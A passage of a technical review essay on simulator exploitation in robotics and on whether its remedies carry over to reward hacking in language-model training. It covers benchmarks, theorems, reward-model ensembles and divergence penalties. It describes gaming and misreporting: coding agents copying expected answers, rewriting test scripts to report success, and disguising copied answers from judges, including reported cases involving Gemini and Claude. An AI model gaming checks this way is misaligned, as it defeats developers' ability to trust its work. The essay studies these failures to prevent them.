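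In a final experiment, Singh started from the released simulator and trained it a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 modified copies predicted the next step, and the state eight steps ahead, more accurately than the original. Yet 13 of them no longer produced walking policies, in some cases after only 20 additional training updates. Running the developers' trusted policy inside each copy was a better guide than prediction accuracy. Copies tended to produce policies that could walk when the trusted policy tracked its commands well in them and the five predictors disagreed little while it walked. Singh cautions that this test may only measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and a team building its first simulator would have no trusted policy to run.

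The audit covered one robot, used no hardware, and trained its policies only briefly. The single-network simulators were also trained on about 0.1% as much data as the original. The audit therefore does not refute the developers' results, but it shows that a simulator's accuracy on recordings is a poor guide to whether it is safe to train in.

### Why networks can agree and all be wrong

Each network's prediction can be split into three parts:

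prediction of network i = truth + shared error + individual error of i

Subtracting one network's prediction from another's cancels both the truth and the error the networks share, so their disagreement contains no information about that error, however large it is. Domain randomization has the same weakness.

Networks share errors because they learn from the same recordings and usually have the same design. If no recording contains a fall, every network can learn that episodes always continue, and their predictions will agree even as the robot tips over. Adding more networks doesn't help, because they would learn the same error.

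The released ANYmal simulator is especially prone to this. Its five predictors are separate output layers on one common network, so each shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Their disagreement ranks errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for predictions 100 steps ahead, but it is far too small. At that distance, only 4.6% of true outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. In Singh's rebuilds, training five fully separate networks made the estimates about twice as well calibrated, though still much too confident.

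A larger penalty weight cannot correct this, because the shortfall grows over a simulated run. To cover 68% of outcomes, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times as large one step ahead and 31 times as large 100 steps ahead. Any fixed weight would therefore be too large at the beginning of the run or too small by the end.

Optimization makes shared errors more dangerous. A penalty removes the incentive to exploit errors that the networks disagree about, so the best remaining way to gain score is to exploit favorable errors that they agree on. A penalty that works well for ordinary policies can therefore fail for the ones that training selects.

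### Training the simulator against a policy that seeks its errors

An alternative is to find the errors and correct them. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average prediction error is the wrong thing to minimize. A simulator can be right 99% of the time and still be wrong about one step that a policy learns to repeat. They propose choosing the simulator by its worst case:

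minimize over simulators: max over policies of | real return − simulated return |

This objective also ignores errors that don't affect any policy's return. For example, a simulator trained for average accuracy may use much of its capacity to model the static on a television in the background. A simulator trained on the new objective can leave the static out.

Checking every policy is impossible, so Dann and colleagues turn the search for the worst one into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A second policy acts in the real setting, and its reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error there. They prove that

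largest gap in return for any policy ≤ γ × L × highest total error that any policy can collect

where L limits how quickly a policy's expected return can change as the state changes. If even a policy that looks for errors finds few of them, no policy can gain much from exploiting the simulator. The reverse does not follow, because a large prediction error may have no effect on the return.

The algorithm repeats four steps:

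1. Train a network called a *critic* to distinguish real next states from simulated ones.
2. Adjust the simulator to reduce the differences that the critic finds.
3. Train the error-seeking policy, using the critic's estimate of the error as its reward.
4. Run this policy in the real setting and add what happens to the training data.

Dann and colleagues tested the resulting simulators on four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, swinging up a pendulum, and reaching for a target. Each method could use a million steps in the "real" environment, which was also a physics simulator. They trained a new policy entirely in the learned simulator, with no uncertainty penalty, and ran it in the "real" environment. With their method, the policies came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks. The comparison method trained its simulator for average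 accuracy, on data from a policy that sought ordinary reward. Its policies failed on every task except balancing the pole.

The two methods collect data and train the simulator differently, so the comparison does not show which change mattered more. It also doesn't include MOPO, MOReL or any other uncertainty penalty. In a test of prediction accuracy on five simulated systems, the new method reduced errors in the most sensitive situations, such as ground contact, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. But in that test the ordinary simulator had only the initial data, which contained few such situations, while the new method could collect more. On the pendulum system, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in sensitive situations fell by more than half.

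An earlier paper, *Minimax Model Learning* (Voloshin, Jiang and Yue, 2021), applies a similar worst-case objective to fixed recordings. It gives extra weight to recorded situations that a new policy might visit more often, and trains the simulator to do well under the least favorable weighting. This requires the recordings to include every kind of situation that the policy might reach. The method would not have helped with the ANYmal recordings, because they contain no falls to reweight.

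The error-seeking policy could collect the missing data on falls, but only by making a robot fall. MOPO and MOReL can work with existing recordings, whereas the method of Dann and colleagues needs continued access to the real setting, where the policy must be allowed to behave badly. That is easy to arrange when the "real" setting is another program, but it could damage a physical robot.

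## The argument that these methods carry over to reward hacking

A language model that misbehaves in a coding sandbox breaks no hardware, so language-model training might seem an easy place to reuse the roboticists' methods. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Simulator exploitation and reward hacking are the same kind of failure.
2. Designers can name the flawed parts of the training environment, or learn what they are from a few checks.
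3. Designers can vary or penalize those parts without destroying the task.
4. Designers have a trusted evaluation to compare against, such as hidden tests or expert review.
5. The policy cannot easily exploit a flaw that all the variants share, or satisfy the penalty instead of doing the task.

Not every method needs all five. Domain randomization can run without a trusted evaluation, though checking whether it worked still requires one. The transferability approach doesn't need a list of flaws, but it can't start without trusted checks.

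### A coding task with an editable test file

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark in which a coding agent works in a folder with four files: a problem statement, a solution template, a list of test cases with their expected answers, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. The agent can read, edit and run all four. The researchers hold back 30% of the test cases, up to ten, and don't tell the agent about them.

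Suppose a developer uses this folder to train a policy to write a program that finds the shortest route between two towns on a road map. The reward is 1 if the script reports that every test passed and 0 otherwise. An honest policy writes a route finder, but a dishonest one can get the same reward by copying the expected answers into its program or editing the script so that it always reports success.

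Jakobi's distinction between base set aspects (real) and implementation aspects (artificial) divides the coding task like this:

| Part of the task | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The problem statement | Base set | Users also describe what they want |
| The way Python runs the program | Base set | It works the same way after training |
| The rule that links a map to its shortest route | Base set | The program has to get this right |
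| The choice of maps in the test file | Implementation | Users have other maps |
| A readable file of expected answers | Implementation | Users don't have the answers yet |
| A reward that depends on an editable script | Implementation | Editing the script doesn't help the user |
| Any expected answer that is wrong | Implementation | It contradicts the problem statement |

A single test case has both kinds of aspect, like the sensor readings in Jakobi's simulations. The length of the shortest route, 42 km, is a fact about the map, but someone chose arbitrarily which map the script checks.

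The sorting also depends on what the model is for. Programmers who maintain software edit tests, for instance when a feature changes. For a model meant to do that job, access to the test file belongs to the base set, and only the link between the edited script and the reward is artificial.

### One definition for two failures

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of hacking. It compares two reward functions, the true one and the *proxy* that training uses. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The two are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies A and B with

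J₁(A) > J₁(B) and J₂(A) < J₂(B)

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation with the same two inequalities, but the reward function stays fixed and J₁ and J₂ come from two *transition models*, which give the probability of each next state after an action. One describes reality and the other describes the simulator. The paper calls any such reversal a *value inversion*.

In the route task, an honest program might work on nearly every map but earn 0 because it runs too slowly on one test map. A program that contains the copied answers earns 1, though any user would prefer the honest one. This is hacking, because the files and Python behave as they would anywhere and only the reward is wrong. It would be exploitation if, for example, the program had to query a simulated map server that never timed out, and training favored programs that fail when the real server times out.

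### Why inversions are nearly unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that an inversion exists under three conditions. Each score must distinguish between at least some policies, and the two scores must not rank all policies identically. The set of policies must also be rich, meaning that it contains some policy along with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in action probabilities. The result covers both kinds of failure, and Skalse and colleagues' earlier theorem about rewards follows from it.

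The reason is easiest to see from the effects of small changes. Suppose the policy can put more or less effort into handling one-way streets and into handling very large maps. The tests contain mostly one-way streets, while users have mostly large maps:

| One more unit of effort on | Test score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| One-way streets | +3 | +1 |
| Large maps | +1 | +3 |

Both kinds of effort raise both scores, and neither is cheating. But if the policy adds one unit of effort on one-way streets and removes two units on large maps, the test score rises by 3 − 2 = 1 while usefulness changes by 1 − 6 = −5. A step like this exists wherever the two columns are not proportional. The scores always agree only if the columns are positively proportional at every policy, in which case both scores rank all policies the same way.

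The theorem still applies if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best score, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

The theorem does not strictly apply to a language model, however. Even a network with billions of adjustable numbers has far fewer of them than there are texts it might have to respond to. It can therefore represent only a small fraction of all policies, and this set is not rich in the sense the theorem requires. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of this kind allow an unhackable proxy and others don't. We should still expect inversions in language-model training, but the theorem doesn't prove that they exist there.

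### Finite sets of policies

If the policy has only finitely many options, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that doesn't rank everything exactly as the true reward does. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition missing from the original theorem.) In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Tests that check two of three equally important features would be unhackable for the same reason, as long as the policy can only include or omit each feature.

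World models have no matching guarantee. The counterexample in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step, one never does, and one earns it only in the first state. Every transition model ranks these policies in the same order, so no safe model can rank them differently. This disproves the general guarantee, but the example is harmless because no model could be exploited there either.

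### From exploitation to hacking, but not back

Every case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of hacking. If policy A is better in reality but the simulator favors policy B, we can keep the real transitions and define a new reward that favors B. The new reward for an action in a given state is how often B takes that action there in reality, minus how often A does. For example, if A writes a route finder once and B copies the answers once, the new reward is −1 for writing the route finder and +1 for copying. B beats A by 2 under the new reward, while the original reward still favors A, so the two rewards are hackable.

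This construction supports the analogy less than it seems to. It reproduces one already identified inversion between two policies, not the simulator's whole pattern of errors. It also rewrites exploitation as hacking, whereas applying a simulator method to hacking would call for the reverse, which is not always possible. For example, if the true reward is given for one action and the proxy reward for another, and two policies each always take a different one of these actions, then the proxy is hackable. But neither policy's score depends on what happens next, so no error in the transition model could change their ranking.

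A language model that answers a single question is in much the same position. It writes an answer, a reward model scores it, and the episode ends. There is no simulated future to get wrong, so the step-by-step penalty of Eysenbach and colleagues would be zero throughout. A method carried over to this setting has to target errors in the reward instead.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest published case for carrying the methods over, but it offers limited support for using them against reward hacking. Liu and colleagues sort the differences between an agent's training and its deployment into observations, actions, transitions and reward, and recommend solutions from robotics, including domain randomization. Many of their examples concern fragility. For instance, GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when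 users wrote in Chinese instead of English. This is a failure to generalize, not a hack, because nobody had optimized the model to exploit English. For the reward, their main concern is that training ignores delays and costs, and they do not list domain randomization among the classical remedies for a faulty reward.

### How far ahead an imperfect model is safe

Small inversions may not matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version with a tolerance ε, which counts an inversion only if each score favors its preferred policy by more than ε. Let δ be the simulator's largest error about the probability of any outcome of a single step, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. No inversion larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

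H = ½ × [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

The effective horizon is roughly the number of future steps that count. With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, the square root is √(0 + 400) = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. This allows a discount γ of up to about 0.91. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon only to 101 steps.

Some simulators reach this limit exactly, so no better general formula exists. But most will do better. In two small examples from the paper, with an effective horizon of 10, the actual inversions were well below the limit:

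| Simulator's error δ | Largest inversion the formula allows | Largest actual inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 8.79 | 0.66 |
| 0.64 | 8.52 | 4.35 |

The simulator with the larger error was much less exploitable.

The formula covers only errors in transitions. Copied answers earn a false reward even when the task takes a single step, so shortening the horizon doesn't prevent copying.

### What the theorems leave open

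The inversion theorem does not show how large an inversion is or how easily training will find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts behavior that the true reward favors and the proxy doesn't. For example, a robot that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change, but that failure is not a worrying kind of hacking.

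*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under that policy. Suppose a model solves 40% of route problems before training, and afterwards solves 50% and copies the answers on another 30%. This isn't hacking by this definition, because the model's real performance rose, but a developer would still want to prevent the copying.

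Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy reward more strongly lowers the true reward. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimized the proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the risk for language models, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often doesn't cause this decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise points out that a single score can lose information and still order the outputs correctly for a given task.

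An inversion that is hard to find at first can become common during training. If a policy copies answers once in a thousand attempts, training reinforces the copying each time it works. *SimHack* (2026) describes training that finds such initially rare hacks and rapidly amplifies them. Both failures can reverse a ranking, but whether a countermeasure works depends on details that the definitions leave out, so the formal link between the two is limited.

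### Can designers find the flawed parts?

The table of base set and implementation aspects was easy to write because the folder has only four files. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that designers can't do this in general. People often can't state everything they want until a counterexample reveals an omission, and these are hard to predict. The team removed later versions of the code from its training repositories, which could reveal the solution, and cut off internet access on tasks that didn't need it. It still considers these measures insufficient because better policies find shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

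Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn a similar worry into a theorem. They assume that each tool adds at least one aspect of quality, and that some fraction α of the pairs of tools adds another, because the agent can combine the tools well or badly. With T tools, the number of aspects is then at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

Suppose α = 0.1 and designers can make two checks per tool. With 10 tools there may be as few as 14.5 aspects, which 20 checks could cover. With 100 tools there are at least 595 aspects for 200 checks, so coverage is at most 34%, and with 1,000 tools it is at most 4%. The policy then puts too little effort into the unchecked aspects.

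This conclusion holds only if each check covers one aspect. A test of a whole job can cover many combinations of aspects without anyone listing them. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for large programming tasks, the visible tests for a database check individual commands, while the hidden tests use queries that combine them. A failed query can reveal a flaw that nobody had listed.

Jakobi dealt with unknown flaws by listing only what the designer trusts, and for the route task that list has three entries. A designer could move the files, change the test script and draw new maps in each episode without knowing which of these a policy might exploit. The transferability approach requires even less foresight from the designer, but it learns only from behavior that someone has checked. If no checked solution copies its answers, a predictor fitted to those checks has no basis for penalizing copying.

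Domain randomization also has to include something close to reality. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that it can succeed without any real trials, but the proof assumes that one of the simulated variants is exactly the real environment. An engineer can reasonably expect the true friction to lie between 0.5 and 3, but no range of test suites is sure to include one that captures what the user wants, and varying the order or number of the tests doesn't create such a range.

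### Can they be varied or penalized safely?

A designer can vary the maps only if someone can work out the right answers for the new ones. A slow but correct program can produce those answers for route finding, but nobody has such a program for a task like "make this website easier to use".

Careless variation damages the base set. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes the expected output of a test so that it contradicts the specification. This measures reliance well, because a policy that still passes must be relying on the test instead of the specification. Training on this variation alone would be useless, because an honest solution would always fail and only cheating would earn reward.

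Even careful variation has to make cheating pay less than honest work. Suppose the script checks only the visible maps in a fraction p of episodes and adds new ones in the rest. Copied answers then earn an average reward of p:

| Honest success rate | Copying loses if p is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 0% | Never |

The case in the last row can occur in practice. Gabor and colleagues found problems with several valid answers where the tests accepted only one, sometimes an arbitrary one. An honest policy has almost no chance of passing these tests, so any episode in which copying works reinforces it. Removing such tasks helps more than randomizing them.

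Penalties can also punish honest work. In six of Gabor and colleagues' runs, Google's Gemini deleted the test script after writing a correct solution, apparently because training had taught it to clean up files. A penalty for any change to the test files would count this as cheating. The transferability approach has the same problem with gaits that work well but differ from the simulation.

The editable script may not need variation or a penalty. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies a model that rewrites its own tests, and notes that denying it permission to edit them is generally simpler than the internal intervention the paper develops. The robotics methods are more useful for flaws that restricting access can't fix, such as a limited set of test maps or a reward model's biases.

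### Is there anything to trust?

A tape measure can show how far a robot walked across a room. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that learning from reward can be hopeless without something equally trustworthy. If any kind of error is possible, every true reward function has an opposite that, combined with different errors, produces exactly the same observations. A report that all tests passed could come from a world where passing is good or one where it is bad. In the worst case, every policy then falls short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst policy does.

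*The Verification Horizon* argues that no available check of code is at once cheap, faithful to what people want, and hard to fool:

- Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of what people want.
- AI judges are cheap and cover more, but a stronger model can exploit them.
- Expert review covers a lot and is hard to fool, but it is too slow for large-scale training.

Asking an AI to write better checks does not yet solve this. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from specifications for 291 tasks. The checks both caught the faulty program and accepted the correct ones on only 45% to 63% of the tasks.

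Hidden tests can miss the same shortcuts as the visible ones if both come from the same source. In three of Gabor and colleagues' runs, Anthropic's Claude wrote a shortcut that passed both sets without being a general solution. The test cases were poorly distributed, so neither set included a case that exposed the shortcut.

However, the transferability approach needs only a few checks, so each one can be expensive. For code, the checks could be expert reviews. They can also be imperfect. Everitt and colleagues prove that a policy can learn the true reward when at most q states give false readings, provided it can observe each state's value either from another state known to be safe or from more than 2q states in total, since most of those readings are then correct. By analogy, three graders are enough if at most one can be wrong about a program.

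That limit is hard to justify. Three AI judges trained on similar data can all be wrong about the same program, so the majority can be wrong too. Everitt and colleagues note that if every reading is corrupt in a consistent way, the situation looks exactly like one with no corruption.

Expert review also differs from a robot trial because training on it can make it less reliable. A robot can train on a real floor any number of times without making the floor a less accurate test. But if reviewers' ratings feed into the reward, training favors whatever impresses reviewers, including code that only looks right. Developers can limit this by keeping some reviews out of training, but those reviews can reveal hacking, not discourage it.

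### What if every variant has the same flaw?

Suppose every episode uses a new map, but the map generator only makes small ones. A policy can then search small maps exhaustively, return a guess for large ones, and pass every version of the test. Similarly, several reward models can share a flaw. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining reward models reduced hacking but did not prevent some hacks, because all the models made similar errors.

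A policy can also avoid a penalty without doing the task. If the penalty applies to editing the test files, the policy can copy the answers into its program instead. If an AI judge checks for copied answers, the policy can disguise them as a table of precomputed distances. Each new penalty removes one way of cheating and makes the remaining ways more rewarding by comparison.

A capable policy may also recognize which variant it is in, and Chen and colleagues' guarantee for domain randomization depends on this ability. In the coding task, the policy could copy answers only when the folder looks like one whose grader uses just the visible maps. Developers who tested it only in other folders would see honest behavior, but it might still cheat in real work that resembled the vulnerable folder.

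Jakobi would reply that the remaining exploits only have to be harder to find, or less rewarding, than honest work. This is most plausible when the policy already solves a good share of the tasks honestly and the remaining exploits are complicated. It is least plausible for a strong model on tasks it can't yet do, because honest attempts earn nothing and the model is skilled enough to find a complicated exploit.

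Developers can also limit how far they optimize the policy. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping early that provably prevents the true reward from falling, though it might forgo improvements from further training. The Qwen Team prefers to continue training and improve the grader as the policy finds new exploits, much as roboticists correct a simulator after real trials. Either way, if a new exploit gets past every check the developers have, they won't know that the grader needs another correction.

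## Penalties on errors in learned reward models

A reward model learns from a limited set of human judgments, much as a learned simulator learns from a limited set of recordings. Training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. Developers can deduct reward where several reward models disagree, where the policy strays from a trusted policy, or where an answer has a feature known to mislead the reward model. The underlying idea, that a reward function should be trusted less outside the situations its designer had in mind, was first developed for a simulated robot.

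### Lava that the designer never considered

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer checks the reward function on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. The reward function's value for lava is arbitrary, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

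Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the environment they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp( β × true return of the behavior it produces in training )

A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

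Suppose the true value of a lava tile could be −10, 0 or +10. The training maps have no lava, so the robot behaves the same way on them whatever value the written reward gives lava. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, which the designer left out, and the robot stays as uncertain among the three values as it was before. The written reward does provide evidence about grass, because it makes the robot walk around grass in training.

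This uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava, since the three values average to zero. The robot also has to plan cautiously. It samples several possible true rewards and assumes the worst of them at each step, so lava counts as −10. The worst case has to be measured against a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward function does not change what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the robot's average behavior in training. The robot then tries to match that behavior when it is unsure.

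The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. In a version that modeled reward hacking, two sensors gave matching readings on every training tile, but one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The literal robot could go to the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized.

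The method worked less well when a classifier first labeled every tile as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target, and the robot had to plan with that label. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. The method needs a set of possible rewards that includes one close to the true reward, and it has to solve a planning problem for many of them. That is impractical for a language model, but several trained reward models can stand in for the set.

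### How true reward rises and falls

Measuring the damage from a flawed reward model requires knowing the true reward throughout training, and human ratings are too expensive to collect that often. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

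They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was *best-of-n*, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to give that answer. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores follow these formulas:

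- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes the early improvement and β the later decline. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 with about 150 samples and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This pattern, in which the proxy score rises while the true score falls, is called *over-optimization*.

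Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at about the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, but comparing two sizes gives only weak evidence about today's much larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

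Random noise in the proxy can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but under standard assumptions it cannot make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and the policy will eventually produce answers that are far too long.

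They also calculated the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during training. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score, if α and β stay the same in every round.

### Disagreement among reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested a countermeasure in a similar setup. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

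Suppose one of five reward models overrates padded answers. It gives a padded answer 7 points while the other four give it 2, and all five give a better answer 2.5.

| Rule | Padded answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1 | 2.5 |

Only the mean prefers the padded answer.

Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and used an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with single reward models. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to over-optimization, but the two cautious rules did not.

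In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL divergence penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably lowering performance. Eliminating over-optimization with a KL penalty alone required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

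cautious reward = −β × log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

E averages over the plausible scores r for an answer, and β is now the weight of the KL penalty. The formula approaches the mean when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. This approximation can be poor when one model disagrees strongly with the others. With β = 1, the full formula gives the padded answer 2.2 points, while the approximation gives it 1, which is lower than any of the five scores.

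These rules all depend on the reward models making different mistakes. The five models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared the same pretraining, the first stage, in which a network learns from general text. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the pretraining for each model, with a different random seed each time. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the answers that a single reward model scored highest beat the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining to 90%.

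Some hacks persisted even when the reward models in the ensemble were pretrained separately. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a chat assistant were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong.

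Every reward model in the ensemble favored these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem, as with the simulator ensembles for walking robots. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but are overconfident about answers far from the training data.

More varied models may not solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four language models from different developers. The policy's accuracy on grade-school math problems improved at first, then fell while the average judgment kept rising. However, one of the four judges was the policy itself. The experiment also used a plain average, so it does not show how well a penalty on disagreement would have worked.

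*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why averaging reward models helps, and a rate at which the benefit grows with the number of models. The argument holds only if the average moves closer to the true reward, so it does not cover errors that all the models share.

### Distance from a trusted policy

Developers can also use a trusted policy as the reference, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The standard KL penalty deducts the following from the reward for each answer:

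β × log( probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the trusted policy )

A KL penalty does not require anyone to know what is wrong with the reward model. But it also penalizes improvements, since a better answer may be one the trusted policy rarely gives. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far from the initial policy, but did not give a better gold score at the same distance.

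In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue for a different measure, the *chi-squared divergence*. It averages the probability ratio itself, minus 1, instead of its logarithm. The two measures can disagree about which change is larger:

| Change in the policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A common kind of answer goes from 25% to 50% | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| A one-in-a-million trick goes to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |

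A KL penalty is smaller for the new trick than for the other change, while a chi-squared penalty is extremely large for the new trick. The chi-squared penalty is therefore useful against hacks that the trusted policy almost never uses.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward on the trusted policy's behavior, and measure both improvements in standard deviations. Then

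true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy improvement − √( (1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence ) ]

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true reward improves by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. The bound also implies a weight for the penalty, but calculating that weight requires knowing the correlation, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

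They tested both penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model serving as the true reward:

| Training | True reward (median of 5 runs) |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy, no further training | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse. The difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so this experiment is weak evidence that chi-squared is better.

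The choice of what the penalty compares matters more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the trusted policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action. For a model that gives a single answer, this is equivalent to comparing actions. With the chi-squared version of this penalty, the true reward was −47.6, compared with −72.6 for the trusted policy, −74.8 for a chi-squared penalty on actions alone, and −599 for a policy trained without a penalty.

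### Penalties on a named feature

If developers know which feature the reward model overrates, they can penalize it directly. The best-studied example is length. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount α for every token (a word or part of a word):

penalized reward = reward − α × number of tokens

This also penalizes answers that need to be long. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead tries to remove the effect of length from the reward model itself. The reward model has two outputs, and their sum has to predict which answer people prefer. Training makes one output correlate with length as strongly as possible and the other, the quality output, as weakly as possible. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output.

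People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. An ordinary reward model was right 86.8% of the time when the preferred answer was longer, but only 39.3% when it was shorter. ODIN reduced the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) from 0.42 to 0.01, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But ODIN was right only 45.4% of the time when the preferred answer was shorter. This may be because ODIN removes the correlation across answers to many questions, whereas each test compares two answers to the same question.

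Policies trained with ODIN did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. When the answers being compared had similar average length, both GPT-4 and eight college students preferred ODIN's. However, removing one feature does not fix errors in the rest of the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

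Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, look for the flawed features in a model that has already learned to hack:

1. They collect answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning, and train a network to recognize which came from the later model. The network's score approximates the reward that the model learned to pursue.
2. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks down a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This turns the score into a sum of contributions from individual features.
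3. They compare these contributions on known hacked answers with their usual values. A feature counts as hacking if it raises the score on hacked answers and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal.
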